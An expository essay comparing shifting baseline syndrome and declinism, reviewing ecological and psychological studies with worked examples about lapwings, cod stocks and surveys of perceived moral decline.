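# Declinism and shifting baseline syndrome: why people miss real decline and also see decline that is not there

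## Two opposite claims about how people judge change

In shifting baseline syndrome, what people accept as normal drifts towards present conditions, so they miss the full extent of a change. Declinism is the tendency to judge that things have got worse, whether or not they have. Ecologists use the syndrome to explain why people accept depleted seas and countryside as ordinary. The term declinism began in political and historical argument, and psychologists later adopted it as the name of a belief or a bias. Both ideas concern the baseline, the past state that people compare the present with or take as normal. Shifting baselines would lead people to underestimate decline, whereas declinism would lead them to overestimate it or see it where there is none.

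Researchers on shifting baselines hold that people report too little decline, while researchers on declinism hold that they report too much. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, describe how each generation accepts worse conditions as normal than the last one did, and so underestimates long-term environmental change. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, found that people in at least 60 nations believe morality is declining, although people's descriptions of the behaviour around them have stayed much the same for decades.

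The two claims give experts a reason to discount both reports of no change, which may reflect a shifted baseline, and reports of decline, which may reflect declinism. Jones and colleagues want conservation planners to consider shifting baseline syndrome whenever they use local knowledge to set targets, since residents who have only known a poor stretch of river may ask for too little. Mastroianni and Gilbert worry about people asking for too much. In 2015, 76% of Americans agreed that tackling the country's "moral breakdown" should be a high priority for government, and the two psychologists regard this as a wish to spend scarce resources on "an imaginary trend". Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) reported their finding to general readers.

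### Where the two ideas come from

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay about the habits of fellow researchers. According to an article on shifting baseline syndrome in the magazine Pacific Standard, Pauly had noticed that many of them judged the health of a fish population against data from the start of their own careers and disregarded accounts from before industrial fishing. Each new generation of researchers therefore used a smaller fish population as its baseline, and once-abundant species came to look as if they had always been rare. Pauly called this "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species". Even trained scientists with measurements made this mistake, because they lacked or ignored older evidence.

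The choice of baseline can determine whether a population seems to have grown or shrunk. Pacific Standard gives the example of the whooping crane. North America had about 20 of these birds in the 1940s and an estimated 600 when the magazine wrote about them, a thirtyfold increase that conservationists celebrate. But there were perhaps 1,500 in the late 1800s, which makes 600 a 60% decline, and the population was even larger before people began to interfere with its habitat.

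Pauly named the pattern, but H. C. Dannevig, the Australian Superintendent of Fisheries Investigations, had described it in 1903, according to *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023). Dannevig reported fishers' answers when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the "same as before" or "falling off". Opinion changed gradually and evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones. Dannevig took this difference between age groups as evidence of decline, even though the younger fishers could not see the decline for themselves.

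Alleway and colleagues also distinguish an ordinary baseline from a syndrome. Any measurement of change needs a starting point, and a recent one is often the only practical choice. It becomes a syndrome when people routinely start from their own experience, or that of their immediate predecessors, and disregard whatever came before. Writing later in The Solutions Journal, Pauly extended the idea from fisheries scientists to everyone. He argued that every generation uses the world it first becomes aware of as its baseline and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations.

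By March 2023 other researchers had cited the essay 1,560 times, in fields as different as disaster mitigation and ethnobotany, the study of how people use plants. Testing came more slowly. In 2020 Jones and colleagues wrote that there was still little empirical evidence for the syndrome, and then presented some of their own. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports that people's experience had no significant effect on how abundant they believed a set of species to be.

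Psychologists reached a similar idea through work with children. Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 children in grades 1, 3 and 5 from a poor inner-city Black community in the United States about their views of nature. They mostly asked whether the children knew of environmental problems, whether they talked about them at home, and what they thought of someone polluting a waterway. The children were sensitive to nature and aware of environmental problems, though to a degree that varied with age and culture. This led Kahn (2002), in *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, to ask what happens to children's environmental commitments when they grow up in degraded surroundings. He called this problem environmental generational amnesia. Kahn was asking how a whole generation forms its first idea of what nature is like, whereas Pauly had worried about the standards of a profession.

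Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, used "declinism" for a recurring mood in American political writing, which he saw as being in its fifth wave since the 1950s. The fifth wave grew out of academic work on fading American economic power. It gained a wide audience because of the budget and trade deficits, the stock market crash of October 1987 and the success of Paul Kennedy's history of the great powers. Huntington still saw value in the declinists' warnings. Phenomenal World (2026) recalls the argument that they "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting", because a frightened public acts. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, since a warning that helps prevent decline can look mistaken.

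British historians also argued over the term. Jim Tomlinson's *Thrice denied* traces a pattern that recurred across the twentieth century, in which politicians start a story of national decline, historians take it up, and other historians then rebut it. In *The Decline of Declinism*, Edgerton (1997) complained, with reason, that much of the discussion was unclear about what decline meant. British economic growth in the 1950s and 1960s was high by the country's own past standards, yet declinist writing revived in those years, drawing on new statistics that compared Britain with other countries. A country can be richer than ever and still fall behind its rivals, so a claim of decline that doesn't specify the comparison can be true in one sense and false in the other.

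In these debates a declinist was someone who defended a thesis about a country. Social scientists turned declinism into an attitude that surveys could measure by degree. In *Populism, Persistent Republicanism and Declinism* (2014), Mark Elchardus and Bram Spruyt used the word for a very negative view of how society is evolving, and measured it in a sample of 2,330 Dutch-speaking Belgians. Declinism was associated with support for populism, while a weak economic position had no direct influence on that support. In *Diverging Paths to the Self* (2025), Feng, Wildschut and colleagues gave 810 Chinese participants a scale with four statements describing decline ("Things used to be better in the good old days") and four describing improvement. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and the researchers reverse the scores on the improvement items and average all eight to get each person's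 declinism score.

Feng and colleagues distinguish declinism from nostalgia, which is affection for one's own past. On two of the three nostalgia questionnaires they tried, nostalgic people were no more declinist than others. On the third they were, apparently because it includes questions about wistfulness and longing to return to an earlier time. So a person can be fond of her childhood without believing that society has declined since.

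Such a scale does not test whether the respondent is right, so someone living through a real collapse would get a high score for an accurate opinion. In popular use, though, "declinism" has come to imply error. Warwick Business School presented a YouGov poll in which 70 per cent of people in Britain thought the world was getting worse, and attributed the result to loss aversion and to memory's tendency to filter out bad experiences. Those may well be among the causes. But without a separate measurement of what happened, a high figure cannot show that people are biased, and a low one cannot show that they are failing to notice something.

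### Asking about change and asking about the present

Some of the conflict comes from the kind of question researchers ask. People make a trend judgement when they say whether something has got better or worse, as in "Has the bus into town got less reliable since you moved here?" To answer, they have to remember the past or guess about it. They give a level rating when they say how good something is now, as in "How reliable is the bus into town, from 1 to 5?" A single level rating contains no information about change, but if researchers ask the same question again ten years later, the two sets of ratings give a trend without any passenger having to remember the past.

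Mastroianni and Gilbert based their argument on this difference. Some of the surveys they collected asked for trend judgements, such as whether people today are "more or less friendly toward their neighbors" than in the past. Others asked about the present, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" They found decline in the answers about change, but almost none when they compared answers about the present from different years. If a person in 2020 rates people's kindness in both 2020 and 2000, the difference between the ratings is a trend judgement because the rating for 2000 comes from memory, even though the answers look like two level ratings.

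A series of level ratings can mislead because people's standards shift, as Pauly described, just as a trend judgement can mislead because memory fails. Passengers who have got used to late buses may give a 4 to a service they would once have given a 2. Mastroianni and Gilbert note that Los Angeles residents in 1942 and in 2022 might both call traffic "heavy", but it would be a mistake to infer that traffic had not grown. They respond that most of their questions were about particular acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, whose meaning is unlikely to drift. For the same reason, it is better to ask passengers how many minutes late the bus was than whether it is reliable.

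### A grid with room for both errors

Conservation scientists had a classification that covers both mistakes well before the moral decline study appeared. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009) wanted to stop researchers from diagnosing the syndrome too freely. A difference between what old and young people remember proves little by itself, because the old may be wrong. Papworth and colleagues therefore asked for evidence of a real change in the animals or plants concerned, and classified cases by comparing what happened with what people report. The outline below omits the cases in which people are right.

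| What happened | What people report | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A real change | Younger people do not know of past conditions, because they never saw them and nobody told them | Generational amnesia |
| A real change | People who lived through different conditions believe those conditions were like today's | Personal amnesia |
| A real change | People fail to notice a change that took place within their own experience | Change blindness |
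| No change, or a smaller one | People recall a change that did not happen, or a larger one than happened | Memory illusion |

The first three rows cover the under-reporting that worries conservationists, and only the two kinds of amnesia count as shifting baseline syndrome. Much of declinism belongs in the last row, at least when the imagined change is for the worse. Papworth and colleagues applied the scheme to field studies of birds and hunted animals, but nothing in it is specific to wildlife. Alleway and colleagues, who also study shifting baselines, likewise warn that shock at present losses can lead people to imagine "nostalgic pasts" and pristine landscapes that never existed.

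An invented village, Eastmere, shows how the scoring works. Every April since 1980, a warden has walked the same fields and recorded the number of nesting pairs of lapwings, wading birds that nest on farmland. The number fell by two or three a year, from 60 pairs in 1980 to 15 in 2000, and has stayed at 15 since. The warden's notebook is an independent record, which means a direct measurement that does not rely on anyone's memory. It may contain mistakes, because a warden can overlook a nest, but those mistakes will be separate from the villagers' own.

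Suppose that in 2020 a visitor asks three villagers whether there are fewer lapwings than in 1980. Ruth, who is 60, says there are. Her answer is a hit because she reports a real decline. Her brother Tom, who is 58, says the number is about the same. His answer is a miss because he fails to report a real decline. If Tom once knew that the fields were full of lapwings but now remembers them as they are today, he has personal amnesia. If he never noticed the loss of two or three pairs a year, he has change blindness. The visitor can't tell which from his answer alone. Ella, who is 20, also says the number is about the same. She has seen 15 pairs every spring of her life and has never heard of there being more, so her miss is due to generational amnesia.

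The visitor then asks whether there are fewer lapwings than in 2000. Ruth again says yes, but this time her answer is a false alarm, a decline reported where there was none. She may be remembering the real loss of the 1980s and dating it too late. Tom and Ella again say "about the same", and now they are right. The same answers are scored differently because the baseline year has changed, so a question that leaves out the year ("are there fewer lapwings than there used to be?") cannot be scored.

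These terms record the direction of an answer but not its size. If Ruth remembers 30 pairs in 1980, she scores a hit, yet she believes the village has lost 15 pairs when it has lost 45. She misses two thirds of the decline, which is the kind of underestimate Jones and colleagues have in mind. A villager who remembers 200 pairs also scores a hit, despite exaggerating the loss.

Both groups of researchers could be right about their own material, because each mostly studied cases where only one of the two mistakes in the grid was possible. Ecologists who study shifting baselines mostly go to places where wildlife has declined. People there can notice the decline or miss it, but they can't raise a false alarm unless someone asks about a period or a species without a loss. Mastroianni and Gilbert chose a subject in which they found no decline, so there was none for people to miss. Neither group's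 results can show how often the same people would make the other mistake.

It remains open whether the two errors are opposites or whether the same mental habits could lead one person to make both. If both are common, we need to know which kinds of loss people tend to miss, which they tend to imagine, and over how many years. The answers bear on a current worry that artificial intelligence may cause losses too gradual for anyone to notice, such as a slow weakening of skills in people who increasingly hand their work to it. If people both overlook real declines and report unreal ones, can their judgement help detect such a loss, particularly where nobody has kept a notebook like the warden's?

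## How real decline goes unnoticed

People can badly underestimate a loss even when they all observe carefully and remember well. Suppose a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of cod, and the stock falls by 20% between each generation's youth and its old age. Each generation of fishers takes the stock it saw in its youth as the baseline and hears nothing about earlier ones.

| Generation | Stock in its youth (tonnes) | Stock in its old age (tonnes) | Loss it has seen | Loss since the first generation's youth |
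|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 800 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 800 | 640 | 20% | 36% |
| Third | 640 | 512 | 20% | 49% |
| Fourth | 512 | 410 | 20% | 59% |

If a cod stock shrinks by 20% in each human generation, 59% of the cod are gone after four generations and 89% after ten, yet nobody has seen more than 20% disappear. In general, if each generation sees a share *r* of the stock disappear, the total share lost after *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

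This is the simplest form of generational amnesia. All the fishers would correctly say that there are fewer cod than in their youth, and none of them has forgotten or overlooked anything. But they underestimate the total loss, and so misjudge what a recovery would look like. The fourth generation would call the bay full at 512 tonnes, about half of what the first generation knew. To miss the decline altogether, a person has to arrive after it has stopped, as Ella did in Eastmere, or live through a stretch of it too slight to notice.

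Official bodies can set a baseline in the same way. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee based its restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, on data from the previous ten years. Historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, the committee did not account for two centuries of loss or consider restoring the fish communities.

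Generations overlap, so the old can tell the young what they missed. If the third generation of fishers had known that the bay held 800 tonnes in their parents' youth, they would have estimated the loss at 36% instead of 20%. Suzuki (2026), in *On love and legacy*, describes such a correction. When he and his wife arrived on Quadra Island in Canada in the late 1980s, the herring and salmon amazed them. Neighbours who had lived there for 50 years remembered coasts full of red snapper and abalone, with "cod as long as an arm". Suzuki does not check the neighbours' memories against catches, so the story is only an illustration.

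Knowledge of a species can disappear quickly. Samuel Turvey and colleagues interviewed people along the Yangtze about the baiji, a river dolphin that may be extinct. Younger people, especially those under 49, were much less likely to recognise it from photographs, even though the baiji is large and striking and the rural communities had strong ties between generations (reported in Jones, 2021, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*).

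### Forgetting and failing to notice

Personal amnesia and change blindness affect people who lived through the decline, such as Tom in Eastmere. Jones describes several ways Tom could have lost a memory of fields full of lapwings. Memories of specific events lose their context over time and turn into general knowledge. People also tend to assume that the past resembled the present, and they absorb other people's accounts into their own memories.

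If Tom never noticed the loss, the size of the starting population may be part of the reason. Losing two or three pairs a year is a drop of about 4% from 60 pairs but about 11% from 20. Under the Weber–Fechner law of perception, people notice a given change less easily when the starting amount is large. Tom was therefore least likely to notice the loss at the beginning, when the most pairs could still be saved.

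The visitor could learn more by asking Tom how many pairs there are now and how many there were in the past. If Tom answers 15 to both questions, that would suggest personal amnesia, because he is right about the present and wrong about the past. An answer of 60 to both would suggest change blindness, because he still has the old number in mind. The test is imperfect, since a man who never noticed the loss might count 15 pairs this spring and assume there had always been 15.

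Researchers do not all define these terms the same way. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed residents of the Chinese city of Harbin and counted change blindness and even memory illusion as parts of shifting baseline syndrome. The paper on lynx and wolves uses "personal amnesia" for any mismatch between the change a person perceives and the change that occurred. That definition would include people who exaggerate a decline, so a count of personal amnesia based on it would measure something quite different from a count based on the narrower definition of Papworth and colleagues.

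Elders can correct generational amnesia because they have information that the young lack. Ella can ask Ruth about 1980 and learn something true. But if she asks Tom, he will confirm her mistake, and she will have reason to believe him because he was there. Asking more elders helps only if some of them noticed the change and still remember it, and even then Ella can't tell which of them is right. To correct Tom she needs a record that doesn't depend on memory, such as the warden's notebook. Jones points to fishing logbooks, which may also help people recover lost memories, and to photographs. One pair from Florida, taken in 1957 and 2007, shows trophy fish that the same boat caught in the same areas, hung on the same board.

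### What counts as evidence

Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for diagnosing shifting baseline syndrome. The system must have changed biologically, and any change people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. The first condition rules out cases where people report no change because there was none.

A researcher who has met both conditions can then check which kind of amnesia the evidence fits. People describe the present accurately in both kinds, but their accounts of the change differ with age or experience in generational amnesia, while in personal amnesia people of any age believe that nothing has changed.

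Papworth and colleagues applied these rules to three studies of their own. Two were of people who hunt wild animals for meat, one in Gabon and one in Equatorial Guinea, where they interviewed 47 hunters. They did not have enough data on the animals in either place to check the hunters' accounts, so neither study met the second condition or firmly established the first.

In the third study, which met both conditions, Papworth and colleagues asked 50 residents of a Yorkshire village to name the three most common birds then and 20 years earlier, and compared the answers with bird counts. Older and more experienced residents were best at naming the birds that had been most common in the past, which fits generational amnesia. But 36% of the residents named the same three birds for both dates. They tended to choose birds that were common at the time of the interview rather than 20 years before,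 which fits personal amnesia. The study was small, covering one village and a short run of counts.

Jones's review shows that many of the best-known studies of the syndrome fall short of these rules. In the Gulf of California, Saenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many fishing sites that had once been rich. Records suggest that fish there declined steeply over 60 years, but the researchers did not statistically compare the fishers' answers with those records. Muldrow and colleagues studied coral reef scientists in Florida and carefully measured their experience in hours of diving. But they relied on the same scientists' testimony to establish that the reefs had changed, so they had no independent record to check it against.

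Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues interviewed 300 adults in 13 villages in the Bolivian Amazon about deforestation and the disappearance of species. Older people reported more long-term change than younger hunters did, and the researchers attributed the difference to a lack of communication between generations. But they had too little local biological data to match each person's answers to the right place and date.

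### Ten British birds

Jones and colleagues had much better records because volunteers have counted Britain's breeding birds since 1966. Their study, which Jones reprints in the thesis, covers 330 people in south-east England and ten bird species. Three of the species had declined severely across England, the tree pipit by 86%, the cuckoo by 77% and the house sparrow by 70%. Others had increased, including the wren, which more than doubled, and the collared dove, which quadrupled. These changes altered which species were most common, so people could rank a species too high or too low.

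Participants first picked out the species they recognised from photographs. They ranked these birds from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they turned 18, and said whether each had increased, declined or stayed the same. The researchers then used the counts for that person's county and year to rank the same birds. They scored agreement between the two rankings from −1, for the reverse order, to 1, for the same order.

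To meet the first condition, the researchers checked that the order of the birds had changed since each participant was 18, and excluded the two people for whom it had not. Older participants had lived through more change. Young and old agreed equally well with the counts on the present order. Agreement on the past order rose with age by about 0.007 a year, or roughly 0.28 over 40 years, even though older participants had to remember much further back.

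Jones and colleagues interpret this as generational amnesia, which concerns conditions that people never saw. The result is certainly evidence that younger people knew less about past birds, but they asked nobody about a time before adulthood. A 25-year-old, for example, had to rank the birds of 2011, when she was 18. Perhaps the younger participants had paid less attention to birds at that age. Jones and colleagues consider differences in childhood contact with nature as a possible explanation, although they found no difference by age in how often participants currently spent time in nature or how connected to it they felt.

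Older people may also have scored well by repeating a familiar order. In 2009 the UK had about 7.7 million wren territories and 5.1 million pairs of house sparrows, but the long-term trends imply that sparrows were much more common than wrens in the 1970s. Someone who has always thought of sparrows as more common would be right about the 1970s but not about today. Participants of all ages did match the past counts better than the present ones, which surprised the researchers.

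Older people were no more accurate than younger ones at judging whether a species had increased or declined. This casts doubt on the claim that the syndrome stops younger people from seeing change, because the question tested whether they had seen it. Jones later combined British and Finnish answers and found that accuracy about trends depended on the species, not on who was answering.

Personal amnesia was rare. Of the 199 people who had lived in the region at both dates and experienced a change, 37 gave the same order for both. Jones and colleagues classed only four of them, all aged 40 or under, as cases, because their present order also matched the counts perfectly. That is 2% of the 199, far below the 36% in Yorkshire who named the same birds twice. The two figures are hard to compare, because repeating three names is easier than repeating a ranking of up to ten species, and because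 a looser test than a perfect match with the counts would have found more cases.

The researchers also asked how much conservation attention each bird deserved. For the house sparrow, the odds of giving a higher score rose by 3.6% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had nearly three times the odds of a 30-year-old. Scores for the tree pipit followed a similar pattern, but scores for the cuckoo did not. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the syndrome weakens support for declining species. Yet older people also gave higher scores to the blue tit and the goldfinch, which had not declined over the long term, so some of the difference may reflect a general concern for birds.

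Royal Holloway's *Younger generation fail to notice environmental decline due to generational amnesia* (2020) quotes Lizzie Jones, the lead researcher, calling for more communication between generations. That would be a sensible remedy, but the survey offers little direct support for it, because people who recognised more species had learned more from their own experience and from books. The participants also probably knew more about birds than most of the public, since the researchers recruited them online, largely through conservation charities, bird groups and academics.

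*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found no effect of experience among people working on UK nature reserves. This is more telling because Pauly's original worry was about professionals, so reserve managers might seem the most likely people to show the syndrome. Jones, Turvey and Papworth asked them how many birds of six species there were, the most there had been, and how many the reserve should aim for. Any differences by experience were so small that they would matter little in practice even if a larger study confirmed them. Reserves often keep their own bird counts, which may spare a new manager from relying on a predecessor's memory.

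A short record can also hide a real age effect. The counts Jones used for south-east Finland began in 1984, so they covered less of what older participants had lived through. When a study covers only part of the range of experience, the link between age and change looks weaker than it is. Jones calculated that such a study could need up to 45% more participants to have the same chance of detecting the link.

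### Seventy-three studies together

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 quantitative studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. The studies contained 77 separate measures from 30 countries. In some studies, researchers asked people what state of nature they thought was normal or healthy. In others, they asked how much change people had perceived, which is a less direct way to learn about a baseline.

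The studies were too different to average, so Soga and Gaston counted how many measures showed older people holding the higher baseline and how many showed younger people holding it. People held a higher baseline if they had a better past state in mind or reported more deterioration. When a measure had several results, the researchers assigned it to one side if more than 70% of the results pointed that way, and otherwise classed it as unclear. They could assign 64 of the 77 measures, and in 55 of those the older people held the higher baseline. If age made no difference, about 32 would have fallen on each side, so chance is a very poor explanation.

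| Subject | Measures | Older people higher | Younger people higher | Unclear | Older higher, as a share of those classed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 77% |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | too few to test |
| All | 77 | 55 | 9 | 13 | 86% |

The pattern appears in both rich and poor countries. It is strongest for depleted resources, mostly fish, and less consistent for climate. Soga and Gaston suggest that fish stocks may have fallen more sharply than other things people were asked about. Most of the climate studies took place in poorer countries, where a change in rainfall can ruin a harvest, so young farmers may pay as much attention to it as old ones. Publication bias is also a serious possibility, because 22 of 23 results went the same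 way and none was unclear. Fisheries researchers often set out to find differences between age groups, and studies that found none may have stayed unpublished.

Vote counting gives a survey of a dozen people the same weight as a survey of a thousand, and a trivial difference the same weight as a huge one. Soga and Gaston counted results by direction whether or not they were statistically significant. The results varied widely among the few studies that measured the size of the gap. In Alaska, the share of people who thought that water had become dirtier or scarcer was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones. The youngest Italian fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference. The reviewed studies scored an average of 2 on a quality scale from 0 to 5, and only half considered any other factor, such as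 gender, that might explain the results.

All 73 studies compared young and old people at a single date, so none could observe a baseline shifting over time. A gap between age groups might mean that a community's idea of normal is falling decade by decade, or it might come from stable differences in how each generation grew up. Researchers would have to ask the same communities the same questions again years later to tell which explanation is right.

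Most of the studies also lacked a detailed independent record, so Soga and Gaston could not measure how much older people's memories exaggerated the change. They think the effect was small, because almost all of the research took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Older people in those places are unlikely to have imagined a decline entirely, but they could still have exaggerated it.

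### Fireflies and medicinal plants

Two recent field studies found less difference between generations than the synthesis would suggest. Rivera Ramírez, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss*, interviewed 112 people about fireflies in Morelia, a Mexican city whose built-up area grew fifteenfold between 1960 and 2020. They divided participants into three age groups (5 to 20, 21 to 50, and 51 or over). Among people over 20, 85% said the places where they had seen fireflies had changed, mostly because of construction. Half of the 16 people who reported no such change were 20 or younger.

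The generations did not differ significantly in their answers about fireflies. About 74% of those who answered said that the insects had become fewer or vanished from their usual places. The young people may have seen a recent decline themselves, since the city was still growing. The researchers could compare memories of the city's growth with maps and satellite images, but they could not check memories of firefly numbers in the same way because nobody had monitored the insects in Morelia over the long term.

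The Morelia interviews also suggest how knowledge gets lost between generations. About 66% of participants said they had told family or friends about their experiences with fireflies, yet 83% said they had never heard such stories. Everyone who had heard one was over 20. Perhaps the tellers mostly talked to people their own age, or the listeners forgot. Either way, older people's accounts of what they pass on may overstate what young people learn from them.

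da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, expected to find the syndrome in north-eastern Brazil. They compared a community beside a forest damaged by fire and logging with one beside a forest that a sugar company guards. In each place they asked adults whether ten native medicinal trees had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with the plants. Age made no significant difference in either community, with 85 people answering in the first and 125 in the second.

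da Silva and colleagues suggest that people keep an accurate picture of the forest because they teach one another about its plants. They also mention that the decline may have been too gradual to separate the generations, and that people grow many of these trees in small orchards near their homes, where the state of the forest would matter less. They describe the study as exploratory, and two communities cannot settle the matter.

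The agreement between young and old could also be a result of forgetting. The question asked people to compare the present with their own childhood, so an 80-year-old was looking back about six decades further than a 20-year-old. If the trees had become steadily scarcer, the oldest people should have reported more loss than the youngest, unless they had forgotten how common the trees once were. Papworth and colleagues would expect such personal amnesia to produce agreement between the age groups, but the groups would also agree if the trees had remained easy to find. Satellite data showed how much forest each area had lost since 2000, but the researchers had no counts of the trees themselves, so they could not tell whether people's shared account was accurate.

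## How decline is seen where none is recorded

Young and old people tend to agree about morality, as they did about medicinal trees in the two Brazilian communities, but in this case they agree that it has declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered surveys on this belief going back to 1949, ran their own studies, and proposed how people could come to see a decline that never happened. By morality they mean everyday conduct, such as whether people are honest and help their neighbours. They left out questions about conduct whose moral meaning has changed or is disputed among Americans, such as men holding doors for women or going to church.

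### The same complaint for seventy years

The two psychologists found 177 questions in which pollsters had asked representative samples of Americans, 220,772 people in all, how other people's morality had changed. For example, Gallup asked in 1987 whether people were more honest, less honest or about as honest as ten years earlier, according to the Harvard Gazette. On 84% of the questions, most respondents reported a decline. Because this figure is a share of questions, a question on which 51% answered "worse" counts as much as one on which 90% did.

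The proportion of respondents who reported decline barely changed between 1949 and 2019. The best estimate is a rise of 0.07 percentage points a year, or about 5 points over the 70 years. The margin of error runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 17, but a second statistical test favoured no trend by about 25 to 1. People also reported decline more often when the question covered a longer period, as expected if they believe things have been getting steadily worse.

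Mastroianni and Gilbert found much the same in 59 other countries, where most respondents reported decline on 86% of 58 questions. In the widest comparison, the Pew Research Center surveyed 40 countries in 2002 and 2006, and a majority in every one called moral decline at least a "moderately big problem". That question is a poor test because it assumes decline and measures only how serious people think it is. Some other questions were vague, mentioning "moral values" without saying which ones or comparing the present with "the past" without giving a date.

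A constant rate of complaint does not show that the complaint is wrong, because people would have given the same answers if morality had fallen by the same amount every decade. The Roman historian Livy lamented the moral decline of his fellow citizens more than 2,000 years ago, and Mastroianni and Gilbert find it hard to believe that morality has been falling ever since. They also point out that people's ratings of the conduct around them have stayed level, but Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* disputes that argument.

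### How much decline people see

The old surveys showed how many people saw a decline but not how large they thought it was. So in 2020 Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different dates.

| Number of people | Ratings of the past | Rating of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 698 | 4.91 for 2000; 4.76 for 2010 | 4.39 |
| 148 | 4.66 for 2010; 4.49 for 2016 | 4.28 |
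| 347 | 5.20 for the year of their birth; 4.89 for the year they turned 20 | 4.28 |
| 319 | 4.89 for 2005 | 4.35 |

The perceived fall on the seven-point scale is moderate, about half a point over 15 or 20 years and nearly a full point over a lifetime. Even the 2020 ratings are above the midpoint of 4, so people seem to think that others are fairly decent but less so than they used to be.

The evidence is thin for Mastroianni's claim, in his newsletter Experimental History, that people can tell the difference even between 2016 and 2020. The gap was 0.21 points in a sample of 148, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the people they had excluded for careless or inconsistent answers. The evidence for differences over longer periods is much stronger.

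All four groups were rating the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have lowered their opinion of the present. But the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 148 people also rated 2018 lower than 2010 by 0.26 points. The older surveys also found the same belief long before the pandemic.

Older people saw more decline over their lifetimes than younger people did, but only because they had lived longer. Dividing each person's perceived decline by their age gave the same annual rate for young and old. Conservatives saw more decline than liberals, but liberals saw it too. In the group of 698, liberals put the fall since 2000 at about a third of a point.

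People could believe in moral decline because they think individuals have become worse as they aged, or because they think better people have died and worse ones have grown up to replace them. The researchers asked the group of 319 about both beliefs. For the first, participants rated people aged 35 to 95 in 2020, both as they were that year and as they had been 15 years earlier. For the second, they compared the 20- to 35-year-olds of 2020 with the 80- to 95-year-olds of 2005.

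Both beliefs helped predict how much decline a person saw overall. Each extra point of perceived worsening within individuals was associated with an extra 0.5 points of overall decline, and each extra point of perceived worsening through replacement with an extra 0.17 points. The smaller figure for replacement makes sense, because most adults alive in 2005 were still alive in 2020. The belief in overall decline is therefore broader than a complaint about the young. However, the researchers inferred these reasons from patterns in the ratings and did not ask people to explain the decline. A person in a gloomy mood might have given lower ratings on everything, which would produce some of the same pattern.

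### Cooperation went up and people guessed down

Researchers can't show that the belief in moral decline is false without an independent record of how people behaved, and everyday kindness is rarely recorded. Mastroianni and Gilbert point out that war, murder and slavery have become less common over the centuries. But when pollsters ask people what they mean by moral decline, most answers are about disrespect and lying. Mastroianni considers the murder rate a poor measure of these, and compares using it to counting nuclear warheads to estimate the number of firecrackers.

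Laboratory games offer a closer measure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or act selfishly. Each earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. In a public goods game, group members decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Researchers have run such games with strangers since the 1950s, so they can compare the choices people made in different decades.

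*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. It found that cooperation had increased slightly. Yu Kou, a member of the team, said the result surprised them.

Mastroianni puts the increase in cooperation among strangers at about 10 percentage points. Walters (2022), in *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, gives adjusted figures of 38% in 1956 and 46% in 2017, a rise of 8 points. The adjustment was necessary because the experiments had also changed, with later studies using more public goods games and fewer male participants, for example.

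The true rise could be much smaller or larger than 8 points. The margin of error that *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* gives for the yearly trend allows a rise of about 1 to 13 points by 2017, starting from 38% in 1956. The date of a study accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the results, so cooperation differed far more from one experiment to another than from one decade to the next. The rise may also have stopped around 1999. When the researchers fitted curves to the data, one showed cooperation rising from 1968 to 1999 and then levelling off, while a more flexible one showed no clear change in any period. They saw no good reason to prefer a curve to a straight line.

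Mastroianni and Gilbert then tested whether people knew about this trend. They explained the Prisoner's Dilemma to participants, asked how cooperation rates had changed, and promised a bonus for a correct estimate. On average, participants estimated a fall of 10 points. If the rate had actually risen by 8 points, their average estimate was off by about 18 points.

This is the clearest example in the research on moral decline of people perceiving a decline that did not happen, because it compares their answers with behaviour that researchers recorded at the time. The bonus gave participants a reason to think about the question rather than repeat a common complaint. Their estimate of a 10-point fall would be wrong even if cooperation had stayed level.

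But hardly anyone has memories of how often people cooperated in psychology laboratories, so the participants' mistake was not a memory illusion. They must have guessed, probably from a general belief that people have become more selfish. Their mistake shows how people apply a belief in decline to a subject they know nothing about, but it does not explain where that belief came from.

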